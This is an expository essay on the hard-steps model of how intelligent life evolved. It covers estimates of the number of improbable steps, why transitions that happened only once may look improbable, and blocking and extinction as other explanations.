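The result surprised Carter. The fossil record seemed to show an important advance every hundred million years or so, and he had expected at least several tens of hard steps. He thought that either Earth might become uninhabitable much sooner than the Sun burned out, because of some unforeseen overheating or cooling, or many of the advances were unnecessary, however improbable they were. He preferred the second explanation. The placenta, for example, looks like progress to placental mammals, but he saw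 no obvious reason why civilization couldn't have arisen among animals that lay eggs.

Both explanations were partly right. By the 1990s, climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would end complex life in about a billion years. This raised the estimate to around five steps, still far fewer than several tens.

Hanson used the fossil record as well as the time remaining. He found five roughly equal periods between major changes: about 0.5 billion years to the first evidence of life, 2 billion more to large complex cells, 0.8 billion to an acceleration in evolution that he tentatively linked to sex, 0.5 billion to multicellular life and 0.6 billion to the present. He adjusted the list because a lack of oxygen or an ice age may have delayed some changes. He settled on roughly seven to nine hard steps, each typically lasting about 0.3 billion years.

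The same duration applies to the time remaining, so Hanson predicted that Earth's window would close in about 0.3 billion years. Most current estimates are at least three times as long. These longer estimates fit nine steps poorly but don't rule them out, since the chance of finishing nine hard steps is 13 percent by $x=0.80$ and 5 percent by $x=0.71$.

In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter revised his own argument. He took a window of about 6 billion years, with a billion remaining, and estimated between four and eight hard steps, most likely six. He matched them to the origin of life, cyanobacteria (the bacteria that evolved oxygenic photosynthesis), eukaryotes, sex, large animals and civilization. But life seemed to have appeared on Earth too quickly to fit the expected gap of about 0.8 billion years between hard steps. Carter therefore suggested that life began on Mars,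 where conditions may have been favourable earlier, and that meteorites carried it here. If life began on Earth, he preferred five hard steps, preceded by an easy origin of life.

The match to the fossil record is weaker than it looks. Under the model, an evenly spaced set of dates is no more probable than any other particular set, because every way of dividing up the time has the same probability density. Anyone choosing from a long list of evolutionary innovations can also find a few that are evenly spaced.

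Andrew Watson estimated four steps in 2008. He reasoned that if we had evolved early in the habitable period, even a sample of one might suggest that the evolution of intelligence was fairly likely, but we seem to have evolved late (quoted in Centauri Dreams, *Life as Rarity in the Cosmos*, 2008). In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), Watson gives three to six steps for a window of 5 to 6 billion years, but he prefers a version with long delays after some steps, which lowers the number to two or three. David Waltham found that as many as twelve steps fell within a 95 percent confidence interval. In a letter to Inference, Hanson summarized the literature as finding Earth's history roughly consistent with two to ten steps.

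The estimated window has since lengthened again. Graham, Halevy and Abbot calculated in 2024 that land plants could survive for another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years if the weathering of rocks depends only weakly on temperature. At the upper end of that range $x$ is 0.71, and the best estimate of the number of steps falls to about three. Carter wrote in 2007 that two steps would be a better bet than five or six if 2 billion years or more remained. He was right, but with 2 billion years remaining, our arrival date would favour two steps over five by only 1.2 to one.

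The start of the window is also uncertain by about 600 million years, and Mills and colleagues put its end between 0.5 and 1.5 billion years from now. Depending on which dates we choose, the best estimate ranges from 3 to 9.5 steps, and chance adds further uncertainty.

### Steps of moderate difficulty

So far every step has been either hard or easy enough to ignore, but real steps could fall in between. The lock with three dials is an example. Its average time was the full hour available, but in the successful attempts it took 12 minutes, almost as long as the locks with average times of 10 and 100 hours.

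For Earth, suppose there are five steps in a window of 5.6 billion years, and four of them are hard. If the fifth is hard too, it takes 930 million years on average in successful histories. If its average wait is a third of the window, or 1.9 billion years, it takes 670 million, and if its average wait is a tenth of the window, it takes 380 million. Individual gaps vary by almost as much as their average length, so with a single history we could easily mistake a step of moderate difficulty for a hard one.

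The difficulty of the steps greatly affects the probability of success but barely affects the likelihood of our arrival date. If five steps each have an average wait of a third of the window, 18 percent of planets like Earth complete all five in time, and the likelihood of our arriving at $x=0.80$, given that we arrived at all, is 2.04. For five extremely hard steps, that likelihood is 2.05. The dates of the earlier steps don't help distinguish the two cases, because when all the rates are equal, the likelihood depends only on the date of the last step.

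The timing fits equally well whether intelligent life evolves on a fifth of Earth-like planets or on almost none of them. The main argument for hard steps is that they require less coincidence. Steps of moderate difficulty produce similar gaps only if their average waits happen to be close to each other and to the gaps, whereas hard steps produce similar gaps even if one is a million times harder than another. This is a good argument if we think the average waits could have been almost anything, as Carter assumed in his original inference.

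### From the number of steps to the rarity of observers

The rates cancel from the dates but not from the probability of success, so the same number of steps can imply very different degrees of rarity. Carter's example was ten steps, each about a hundred times too slow for the window. If they can happen in any order, the chance of completing them all is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{10}=10^{-20}.$$

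Carter thought this more than enough to make us unique in the visible universe. But the visible universe has about $10^{22}$ stars, according to *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026). If each had a planet like Earth, we would expect about a hundred civilizations. If the steps must happen in a fixed order, we also divide the chance by $10!$, or about 3.6 million. It then falls to $3\times10^{-27}$, and we would almost certainly be alone.

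A similar point applies to Hanson's attempt to account for the whole Great Filter. He proposed nine hard steps with average waits of about 30 billion years, a 1 percent chance of a suitable planet and a 1 percent chance that a civilization avoids destroying itself. Each successful step takes about 0.3 billion years, a hundredth of its average wait, so he multiplied eleven factors of one hundredth and got $10^{-22}$. This is too pessimistic because it allows each step only 0.3 billion years, whereas the power law includes every way of dividing the window among the steps. In a window of 5.6 billion years, all nine steps succeed with a probability of about $6\times10^{-13}$, compared with Hanson's $10^{-18}$. With the other two factors included, several hundred thousand stars in the visible universe would still have passed through the filter. The average waits would have to be about 135 billion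 years to give Hanson's figure.

### A prior on the waits

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, fixed the number of steps and estimated the wait for each, without assuming that any of the waits were long. Earlier authors had assumed long waits and estimated the number of steps.

They considered the origin of life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence. In their main case, the window opened 4.2 billion years ago and lasts 5.2 billion years in all, life began 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes appeared 1.8 billion years ago, sex 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence about now. If step $i$ took a time $t_i$ on Earth, the likelihood of a set of rates is

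$$\frac{\prod_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t_i}}{P(\text{all steps happen within } T)}.$$

The denominator corrects for observation selection. As the waits become longer, the likelihood levels off at $n!/T^n$ instead of falling to zero, so the dates can rule out short waits, as in the one-step model, but can't rule out any wait as too long.

They gave each wait a log-uniform prior, which assigns the same probability to every power of ten. The waits ranged from $10^{-14}$ billion years, about five minutes and a generous limit for the fastest bacteria, to $10^{10}$ billion years. With two steps, more than 90 percent of the resulting probability went to waits that would give a planet like Earth less than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligence. With three or four steps, about 99 percent did. Without the correction for observation selection, they found that all the steps would almost certainly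 happen within 100 billion years.

Their figures for longer odds need correcting. They report a probability of over 90 percent that, with three steps, the chance of intelligence is less than one in a trillion. But their results can't all follow from their stated priors. If no wait is longer than $10^{10}$ billion years, two steps can't have a joint chance much below $10^{-19}$, yet they give a 32 percent probability that it is below $10^{-24}$. The published numbers fit the stated priors if the thresholds are powers of $e$, about 2.718, instead of powers of ten. When recalculated for three steps with the thresholds as labelled, the probability that the chance is below one in a trillion is a little over half.

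This correction matters less than the choice of the longest allowed wait. The likelihood is the same for all very long waits, so once the short ones are ruled out, the posterior mostly reproduces the prior. Raising the limit from $10^{10}$ to $10^{20}$ billion years increases the probability that the chance is below one in a trillion from a little over half to about 94 percent, without any new evidence. With a limit of a trillion years, the chance can't be less than about two in a hundred million.

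Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is arbitrary, so they also asked how low it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. With three steps, the limit would have to fall to about 40 billion years to put even 10 percent of the probability on waits that give intelligence a better than one in ten chance, and to about 6 billion years to put half of it there. They think such limits are unreasonably strict, given how little anyone knows about these transitions.

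Their case for allowing very long waits comes from combinatorics. If a step needs one particular combination of $N$ elements, each of which can be in two states, its rate falls as $2^{-N}$. A chain of 300 amino acids has more than $10^{285}$ possible shapes, and a random search for a particular one would take far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has selected sequences that fold reliably. The example therefore supports very long waits only for steps that selection couldn't build up gradually, and biologists disagree about which steps those are. Even so, a limit of 40 billion years on the origin of life seems hard to justify before anyone knows how it happened.

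The astronomer Charles Lineweaver raised a different objection. According to Hanson's letter in Inference, Lineweaver accepted that humans had a low chance of evolving on Earth by now, but denied that this makes intelligence rare elsewhere, because other planets needn't go through the same transitions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if there were a much easier route to intelligence, most observers would have taken it, and we should expect to find an easier route in our own past. This reply assumes that we are typical observers. It also doesn't rule out many other routes, each as difficult as ours, which would make intelligence more common without making our history unusual.

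### What could change the result

A constant rate is the simplest assumption, and a different one can change the expected pattern of dates. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) added catastrophes that can undo a step. If catastrophes do more damage to complex life than to simple life, the gaps between hard steps shrink towards the present, because the later steps had to succeed before the next disaster. The steps would then not be expected to be evenly spaced, and some changes in the last 500 million years could be hard steps that earlier authors overlooked.

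The power law also implies that if red dwarfs' planets are as suitable for life as Earth, almost all observers who will ever live should orbit red dwarfs. A typical red dwarf lasts about a trillion years, roughly 200 times as long as Earth's window, so each of these planets would be 200 times as likely as Earth to produce observers with one hard step, 40,000 times with two and 1.6 billion times with four. Because we don't orbit a red dwarf, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that something makes those planets more than 10,000 times less favourable than Earth, and offer this as a test of their model. Flares, or orbits that keep one side of the planet permanently facing the star, might be enough. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, instead explain our early arrival by proposing that expanding civilizations will eventually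 fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers.

Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, extends this kind of reasoning to universes with different physical constants. He finds the hard-steps model incompatible with the hypothesis that such universes exist, and he also doubts the model on biological grounds. Someone more confident of hard steps than of other universes could instead take the incompatibility as evidence against other universes.

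New dates for steps in the history of life on Earth would do little to narrow estimates of how long those steps take on average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that even evidence of eukaryotes from 3 billion years ago wouldn't rule out an average wait of more than a trillion years for them to evolve. Timing alone could exclude very long waits only if a step happened within tens of millions of years of becoming possible.

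A second independent origin would be far more informative. If a step has an average wait of a trillion years, the chance of a second occurrence in any given billion years is about one in a thousand, so finding one would be strong evidence against a long wait. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of multicellular life, which seems to have originated more than 40 times.

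## Why a transition that happened once is thought improbable

The power law works the same way whatever the hard steps were, so we can't use it to identify them. Nobody can calculate the odds of a cell acquiring a nucleus either. Most authors have instead looked for necessary events that seem to have happened only once in the history of life, and taken this as a sign that they were improbable.

### The candidates

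In 1983 Carter suggested two candidates for hard steps, the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". By the second he presumably meant some change in our ancestors' minds after their lineage split from that of chimpanzees.

The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler gave a longer list in their book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). Mills and colleagues group its ten steps under nine headings: the origin of life, the fermentation of glucose, aerobic respiration (the use of oxygen to release energy from food), oxygenic photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell, a precursor of the eye, chordates (the group that includes animals with backbones), the internal skeleton, and *Homo sapiens*. They put the origin of mitochondria, which Barrow and Tipler counted as a separate step, under the eukaryotic cell.

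They also required a hard step to be unique, meaning that "it must have occurred only once in the entire history of life", and essential for the existence of an intelligent species. Many genes must encode the trait, because they thought that such a trait could hardly disappear without a trace. The step needn't have happened among our own ancestors. Oxygenic photosynthesis evolved in the ancestors of cyanobacteria, and plants acquired it by taking in cyanobacteria that became chloroplasts, but we depend on the oxygen it produces.

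Each of the five most common candidates today corresponds to one surviving clade.

| Candidate | Number of lists, out of eight | Surviving clade |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 | All living things |
| *Homo sapiens* | 8 | Humans |
| Eukaryotic cell | 6 | Eukaryotes |
| Oxygenic photosynthesis | 5 | Cyanobacteria |
| Animal multicellularity | 4 | Animals |

Whether an event is unique depends partly on how we describe it. Multicellular life has evolved dozens of times, so some authors leave animals off the list of unique events. Others keep them because animal cells, unlike those of plants and mushrooms, can swallow other cells. Any event becomes unique if we describe it in enough detail. The vertebrate eye evolved only once, but image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which led the biologist Ernst Mayr to call their evolution "not at all improbable".

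Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, deal with this by counting functions instead of mechanisms, so they treat the evolution of vision as the relevant event. This seems right for Carter's argument, since observers may need to see but don't need any particular kind of eye. Even so, 40 origins of the eye show only that eyes were easy to evolve for the animals that evolved them. If all those animals inherited some rare precursor, the precursor could still be a hard step, which may be why Barrow and Tipler listed it.

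### Why the major transitions are a different list

Hanson and Watson both took candidates from a list of eight "major transitions in evolution" that the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published in 1995. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry defined these transitions mainly as changes in how organisms store and transmit information. In many of them, things that used to reproduce independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger, as when a bacterium and an archaeon merged into the eukaryotic cell. Later biologists made this central to the idea, and a major transition now means the emergence of a new kind of evolutionary individual.

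Under that definition, a major transition need not be improbable or have anything to do with humans. The Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small animals that floats as one, is the product of a major transition, and so are naked mole-rat colonies. Oxygenic photosynthesis doesn't count, because it produced no new individual. The original list ended with human societies and language, but these fail the stricter definition too. Of the five common candidates for hard steps, only the origin of life, the eukaryotic cell and animal multicellularity are major transitions. Mills and colleagues call it a category error to use the list of major transitions as a list of hard steps, so the number of major transitions can't be used to estimate the number of hard steps.

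### What a single origin shows

Suppose that a step happens at a constant rate with an average wait of $w$, and that a time $s$ has passed since it first happened. We should expect $s/w$ further origins, and the chance of none is $e^{-s/w}$. Our existence requires the first origin but no later one, so this calculation needs no correction for observation selection. For eukaryotic cells, $s$ is roughly 2 billion years, which gives the following figures.

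| Average wait | Expected further origins | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion years | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| 10 billion years | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 billion years | 2 | 14% |
| 100 million years | 20 | 2 in a billion |

A hard step should happen at most once, so a single origin is what we should expect. On these figures, a single origin is very strong evidence against an average wait of 100 million years. It favours an average wait of a trillion years over one of a billion by about seven to one, but hardly favours a trillion over 10 billion. Like the dates, it sets no upper limit on the average wait.

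The converse doesn't follow. A single known origin needn't mean that the step was improbable, because the table assumes that every later origin would have succeeded and left evidence that we could recognize. Let $q$ be the chance that a later origin does both. The chance that we know of no second origin is then

$$e^{-qs/w}.$$

Suppose the average wait $w$ for a step is 100 million years, and each later origin has a chance $q$ of one in a thousand of showing up today. Then there is a 98 percent chance that we know of no later origins, even though the step happened about 20 more times over the next 2 billion years. The expected number of known later origins depends only on the ratio $w/q$. Counting known origins therefore can't distinguish a step with a 100-million-year wait whose later origins have a 1 percent chance of showing up from a step with a 10-billion-year wait whose later origins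 always show up.

So there are three ways to explain an apparent single origin:

- *Improbability*: the wait is so long that nobody should expect a second origin.
- *Blocking*: the step was likely, but the first lineage to complete it kept others from doing the same.
- *Loss*: the step happened repeatedly, and extinction or genetic change has erased the evidence.

Blocking and loss both make $q$ small. They overlap when a rival lineage evolves and then dies out. Such a case counts as blocking here if competition from the first lineage caused the extinction. The next section covers loss for other reasons.

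### De Duve's seven mechanisms

The cell biologist Christian de Duve (2005), in the *General Introduction* to his book *Singularities*, divided the possible explanations more finely. He used "singularity" for any unique event or property in the history of life, so that the shared chemistry of all cells counts as well as the origin of eukaryotes. He listed seven mechanisms in order of decreasing probability, and Wilbrecht (2006), in *Cosmic Chemistry and the Origin of Life*, summarizes those that come after the first two. The last is intelligent design, which he mentioned only to reject it as unscientific. The other six are these:

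| Mechanism | How it produces a singularity |
|---|---|
| Deterministic necessity | Physics and chemistry allowed only one outcome |
| Selective bottleneck | Several options competed and one survived |
| Restrictive bottleneck | Existing genomes or body plans left only one way forward |
| Pseudo-bottleneck | Other lineages died out by simple attrition |
| Frozen accident | Chance chose among equally good options, and the choice couldn't be reversed |
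| Fantastic stroke of luck | A highly improbable event happened |

Only the stroke of luck is a hard step. The selective bottleneck includes blocking, and the pseudo-bottleneck is a kind of loss.

A frozen accident involves chance, but it need not be improbable. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, though right-handed ones would presumably have worked as well. If this was a frozen accident, chance determined which hand life settled on, but it may have been nearly certain that life would settle on one. Someone who calls an event contingent may mean only that it could have gone differently, which doesn't make it rare.

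De Duve leaned towards necessity, arguing that chance events become close to inevitable when natural selection has enough possibilities to choose from. He thought life was probably widespread in the universe.

### Incumbency and the pulled-up ladder

In a letter of 1871, Charles Darwin suggested an early version of blocking to explain why we don't see life starting afresh today. He wrote that any promising matter that formed now "would be instantly devoured or absorbed", which wouldn't have happened before there were living things.

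Biologists call the advantage of the established lineage incumbency, or a priority effect. An innovation usually begins as a crude version of what it could become. If nothing else does the same job, it can survive and natural selection can improve it. But if an incumbent has already had a hundred million years of improvement, the newcomer has to compete for the same resources and disappears before it can improve, even if its design would eventually have been better. Tim Lenton and Watson suggested that the first cyanobacteria might have beaten other potential oxygen producers in this way "before they had time to get the biochemistry right".

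The first lineage to make a transition can block rivals only after it has spread. Suppose it needs a million years to fill its niche around the world. If the average wait for the step is 100 million years, the chance that a rival evolves in the meantime is about 1 percent. If the average wait is 100,000 years, we should expect about ten rivals, and the first lineage would have to drive them all to extinction afterwards. Blocking therefore works best for steps of intermediate difficulty, with average waits much longer than the time the first lineage takes to spread and much shorter than the habitable window.

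Bains and Schulze-Makuch describe another way the first success can prevent a second, which they call "pulling up the ladder". An innovation destroys the conditions that allowed it to evolve, but not those it needs to survive. If an incumbent only occupied the niche, the step could happen again after it died out, but here the original conditions would also have to return.

They combine this idea with three models of how innovations happen. On the Critical Path model, an innovation follows reliably once certain conditions are in place, and those conditions need only time to develop. On the Random Walk model, it depends on one or more highly improbable events, which makes it a hard step in Carter's sense. On the Many Paths model, it depends on chance events, but so many combinations would work that one is bound to occur. An innovation that follows a critical path or many paths should happen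 repeatedly unless its first occurrence prevents later ones. The repeated innovations should have similar mechanisms if they followed a critical path and different ones if they followed many paths.

The origin of life is a common example of ladder-pulling. Life probably needed an oxygen-free environment to begin, and photosynthesis eventually filled the air with oxygen. But abundant traces of life predate the Great Oxidation by more than a billion years, so oxygen can't explain why no second form of life established itself during that time. If something blocked it, it was more likely existing organisms devouring the precursors of new life, as Darwin suggested.

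Bains and Schulze-Makuch give the example of the plastid, the part of a plant or algal cell that carries out photosynthesis. They argue that once the ancestor of plants had taken in a cyanobacterium, it had no opportunity to acquire another equivalent partner. This may be right for that lineage, but an unrelated amoeba, *Paulinella*, did much the same thing with a different cyanobacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, according to Mills and colleagues. Algae had existed for a billion years by then, and their presence hadn't prevented another lineage from acquiring such a partner.

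Their case for oxygenic photosynthesis is weaker, as they admit. Oxygenic photosynthesis evolved once, which would fit either a random walk, in which the step was improbable, or many paths followed by a pulled-up ladder, in which the first lineage to succeed shut out the others. They prefer the ladder because oxygenic photosynthesizers are dominant despite fixing carbon by the least efficient of the six known pathways, which they take as a sign that the first lineage to split water won because it was first. But a lineage that split water by luck would also have had no rivals and could have succeeded with a poor carbon pathway, so the inefficiency is about as likely under either explanation.

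### Two ways of living on light

The most detailed case for blocking concerns phototrophy, the use of light for energy. It has evolved independently twice, and in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) asked why it hasn't evolved again in billions of years.

Plants, algae and many bacteria capture light with chlorophyll or its close relatives. The pigment sits in a reaction centre, a cluster of proteins with a mass of at least 150 kilodaltons, often surrounded by extra pigments that act as an antenna. One photon typically moves two to four protons across a membrane, and the cell uses the resulting voltage to make fuel. Many other microbes, especially in the ocean, use a rhodopsin, a single protein of 26 to 28 kilodaltons that holds one molecule of the pigment retinal and moves only one proton per photon.

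Chlorophyll gets more energy out of each photon, which matters when light is scarce. Rhodopsin is so small that it gives a cell more power per unit mass of protein when light is plentiful. Burnetti and colleagues modelled both systems in light ranging from near darkness to equatorial sunlight, giving each the best antenna for every intensity. Chlorophyll performed better below about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, roughly a twentieth of the brightest light in the model, and rhodopsin performed better above it. This closely matches ocean measurements, which show that retinal is unusually common above about the same intensity. Some bacteria and algae carry both systems and change the balance between them as the light changes.

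A third system would therefore face a refined competitor at every light intensity. Because it would start out inefficient, it would lose to these competitors even if it were easy to evolve.

Burnetti and colleagues think the second system could establish itself because rhodopsin came first. Rhodopsin supplies energy but, unlike chlorophyll systems, can't drive the chemistry that turns carbon dioxide into living matter. Even a slow, inefficient chlorophyll system would have given its owner an ability that no rhodopsin user had, and it could have improved from there. If chlorophyll had come first, an early rhodopsin would have offered nothing new. They conclude that a biosphere should have at most two developed kinds of phototrophy, or only one if the first kind can do both jobs.

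The argument about which came first assumes that blocking works, so it isn't evidence for blocking. But some independent signs suggest that rhodopsin is older. It is much simpler, and it absorbs the middle of the visible spectrum, where sunlight is plentiful underwater. Chlorophyll absorbs the colours on either side, as we might expect if it evolved in water where rhodopsin was already absorbing the best light.

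The model gives good reason to think that two mature systems leave little room for a third. But it doesn't show how often a third has started to evolve, and it assumes that the newcomer is inefficient. A newcomer with a new ability could establish itself, as chlorophyll apparently did. Bains and Schulze-Makuch argue that light capture may have evolved four times, counting fungi whose melanin responds to radiation and an aphid that seems to use its pigments to help make fuel. If these cases are real, the established systems haven't stopped new ones from appearing, though they may have kept them marginal.

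One of the five candidates is oxygenic photosynthesis, which evolved once, within the chlorophyll branch of phototrophy. Phototrophy itself is not a candidate, and because it evolved twice, it already looks too easy to be a hard step. Burnetti and colleagues suggest that incumbency might also explain why life and eukaryotic cells each originated only once, but they do not model those cases.

### The objection that blocking is ecologically naive

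Booth and Doolittle (2015), in *Eukaryogenesis, how special really?*, deny that there is rigorous evidence for treating the origin of eukaryotes as a singularity. They think that other lineages may have come close to the eukaryotic cell and died out. They also reject blocking, and call the idea that our own lineage outcompeted these near-eukaryotes "ecologically naive".

The objection has some force because competition rarely leaves a single winner across a whole planet. Bacteria and archaea still flourish alongside eukaryotes. Two forms of phototrophy survive and divide the available light between them. Eukaryotes live as predators, parasites, algae and decomposers, so a single lineage could have taken over all these roles only by outcompeting its rivals in every habitat.

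*Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* gives the example of more than a thousand species of structurally simple eukaryotes that lack mitochondria of the usual kind and many other standard parts. More complex eukaryotes haven't driven them to extinction, so competition from complex cells is a poor explanation for the absence of truly primitive eukaryotes. But all these simple species descend from complex ancestors and lost the parts later. Someone who thinks existing species block newcomers can answer that the niche for simple eukaryotes is already full, and that a newcomer would have to compete with a thousand species that inherited a billion years of refinement. The example therefore counts against the claim that complex cells win everywhere, but not against the general claim that established species block newcomers.

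*Breath-giving cooperation*, a review of theories about the origin of mitochondria, makes a different objection. If new lineages had kept arising and failing to invade occupied niches, we should see some trace of them in the tree of life, and we don't. This objection counts against a weak form of blocking, in which newcomers survive in marginal niches. But if newcomers die out within a few thousand generations, they leave no descendants for us to find.

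### How to tell blocking from improbability

A transition may have happened only once because it was improbable, or because the first lineage to make it blocked later ones. Whatever makes a step improbable was there before the first success, whereas an incumbent is an obstacle only afterwards. We can't tell which explanation is right by counting origins, so we need evidence about conditions before the first success, or in places the incumbent never reached.

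Dates are one source of evidence that a step was improbable. Blocking can explain why a step happened only once, but not why it happened late. If eukaryotic cells evolve after 100 million years on average once conditions allow, the chance that they take more than a billion years is about one in 22,000. A long delay would be good evidence for a rare step, provided that nothing else was holding it back. Mills and colleagues, who think there may be no hard steps, accept that they need a separate explanation for the delays, and they propose that Earth's environment was unsuitable for much of its history. Someone who holds that every candidate step was easy needs blocking or loss to explain the single origins, and the environment to explain the late dates.

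*Metabolic compatibility and the rarity of prokaryote endosymbioses* estimates how difficult part of the origin of eukaryotes was by modelling what happens when one simple cell begins to live inside another. The new partnership almost never grows faster than both of its ancestors. It has to compete with those free-living ancestors, which were also there the first time, so this obstacle suggests that the step is improbable rather than that its first success blocked later ones. In the right conditions, such as a stable supply of nutrients, the partnership may still survive where both ancestors fail. The few known cases of simple cells living inside other simple cells come from stable places, such as a specialized organ of a sap-feeding insect.

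Bains and Schulze-Makuch draw a more hopeful conclusion from the many partnerships in which one organism lives inside another's cells. Between 10 and 15 percent of insects, for example, depend on bacteria inside them for essential nutrients. But nearly all the hosts are eukaryotes, so these cases mainly show that such partnerships are easy for cells that are already complex. The rare bacteria that live inside other bacteria are more relevant, and show that at least this step of the transition has happened more than once.

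Laboratory experiments can test whether a candidate step is hard by removing the established competitors that may have kept it from evolving again. If microbes repeatedly evolved the step without those competitors, difficulty would no longer plausibly explain why it arose only once in nature. Failure to evolve it would be much weaker evidence that the step is hard, because an experiment lasts years and uses a few litres of culture, while the early Earth had millions of years and an ocean.

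The clearest evidence would come from another planet, where a second, unrelated origin of life would be unaffected by anything that life on Earth has eaten or oxidized. For the later steps, we would need a planet that already had life. Complex cells that evolved independently on even one such planet would be better evidence of how difficult that step is than arguments about why Earth has only one kind.

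## How extinction can make repeated origins look like one

Some marine snails have a labral tooth, a spike on the outer lip of the shell that helps them attack their prey. The tooth evolved independently in many lineages, and most of the resulting clades are small. If nearly all of these clades die out over the next billion years and few leave fossils, a biologist of that time might find the tooth in one clade, conclude that it evolved only once, and take this as a sign that it is very hard to evolve.

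The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued in 2006 that we may be making this mistake about much older innovations. Over time, extinction and genetic change erase the evidence that an innovation arose more than once. He called this information loss. Barrow and Tipler had recognised the problem twenty years earlier and tried to guard against it. How much information loss matters depends mainly on how likely a new clade is to survive, which we can estimate with a simple model.

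### The chance that no other clade survives

Suppose a transition happened in our own ancestry, and let $m$ be the number of other origins we should expect. Let $s$ be the probability that the clade founded by any one of them still has living members. If the origins happen at random, the expected number of other surviving clades is $ms$ and, as in the earlier calculation for single origins, the chance that there are none is

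$$e^{-ms}.$$

If $ms$ is well below one, the transition will probably look unique.

We can get $s$ from a birth-death model, in which every species has a constant rate $b$ of splitting in two and a constant rate $d$ of dying out. Consider a clade that starts as one species. In the first short interval $dt$, the species dies with probability $d\,dt$. It splits with probability $b\,dt$, and the clade then survives unless both branches fail. Together these possibilities give

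$$\frac{ds}{dt}=(b-d)s-bs^2.$$

Since $s$ is 1 at the start, the solution is

$$s=\frac{b-d}{b-d\,e^{-(b-d)t}},$$

which is also the formula that Budd and Mann use. If the two rates are equal, it becomes $s=1/(1+bt)$.

The table applies this to clades that began a billion years ago, with ten other origins expected. The rates are per species per million years.

| Splitting rate | Extinction rate | Chance that a clade survives | Average species in a surviving clade | Chance that no other clade survives |
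|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 101 | 101 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 in 10 | 220,000 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 in 2 | $10^{22}$ | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 11 | 11 | 40% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 0.7% |

If lineages split and go extinct at the same rate of 0.1 per million years, a species lasts 10 million years on average, and ten other origins would leave no survivor 91 percent of the time. A hard step would look unique nearly 100 percent of the time, so a single surviving clade favours the hard step by only 1.1 to one, which is almost no evidence. If the extinction rate is nine-tenths of the splitting rate, the ratio is 2.7 to one. If each clade has an even chance of surviving, the ratio is about 150 to one, and uniqueness is strong evidence that the transition didn't happen ten other times.

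These figures assume that all ten lineages arose at the beginning of the billion years. If they arose at random throughout it, the later ones would have had less time to die out. With equal rates of 0.1, we would then expect 0.46 survivors instead of 0.1, and the chance of seeing none would fall from 91 to 63 percent. Information loss therefore best explains an apparently single origin when the transition happened several times early on and then stopped. Anyone who relies on this explanation also has to explain why the transition stopped, and may need incumbency to do so.

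### Which rates are realistic?

Raup (1995) writes in *The Role of Extinction in Evolution* that almost as many species have died out as have ever arisen, and that today's diversity is a trivial surplus. Even a surplus this small can have a large effect on the survival of clades, so it doesn't justify treating speciation and extinction rates as equal. In the birth-death model, a clade's chance of survival, $s$, equals the expected number of species alive now divided by the expected number that have ever lived. Erwin, in *Extinction as the Loss of Evolutionary History*, estimates that living plants and animals are at most 1 to 2 percent of the species that existed over the past 600 million years. If rates had been constant, a clade that began as one species 600 million years ago would have had at most a 1 to 2 percent chance of surviving, and ten such clades would all have disappeared at least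 about 82 percent of the time.

Splitting and extinction rates can't be exactly equal for the big groups, though. Equal rates leave surviving clades with about 100 species on average after a billion years, and land plants alone have more than 500,000. Budd and Mann get clades of realistic size by setting the splitting rate slightly above the extinction rate. In their main example, the rates per species are 0.5107 splits and 0.5 extinctions per million years. With those rates, 2.1 percent of clades last 500 million years, and the survivors have 10,000 species on average.

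No clade can have kept up a surplus of one-half, as in the third row of the table, for a billion years, because it would have produced $10^{22}$ species. But a clade could have had that surplus for about its first hundred million years and then levelled off. The risk of extinction is greatest while a clade has only a few species, so this early surplus would have been enough to give it an even chance of surviving.

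Estimates of that early advantage are misleading if they are based on groups that succeeded, such as eukaryotes or animals. Budd and Mann show that clades that survive for a long time are mostly those that happened to grow quickly at first, so their early growth is weak evidence of how new clades usually fare. In the main example, the survivors start out diversifying about 100 times faster than the underlying average, even though the rates in the model never change. Large clades are even more misleading. If we pick a living species at random, its clade will be about twice the average size, and biologists tend to study the largest clades.

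Clades that died out early are also the least likely to have left fossils. If speciation and extinction rates are both 0.1 per lineage per million years, half of all new clades are extinct within 10 million years and nine-tenths within 90 million. Budd and Mann point out that a group with few species tends to go extinct before it can enter the fossil record. If other lineages completed a transition two billion years ago, we shouldn't count on finding their remains.

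*Theoretical size distribution of fossil taxa* notes that palaeontologists disagree about whether constant rates suit the history of life. Raup distinguished background extinction, which strikes species independently, from episodes that kill many at once. Mass extinctions don't necessarily make it easier to lose all the rival clades, because our own lineage went through them too. If a disaster was mild enough for one clade to survive, others like it also had a better chance. Disasters strengthen the case for information loss mainly if they hit some clades, such as small ones, much harder than others.

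### Ten origins of life

The palaeontologists Raup and Valentine (1983) used models of this kind to study the origin of life. Some evidence suggested that life could have started easily on the early Earth, and several starts could have left several unrelated families of organisms today. They concluded that life was unlikely to survive unless it started more than once. They also found that if it started as many as ten times and survived, all but one of the families had probably gone extinct.

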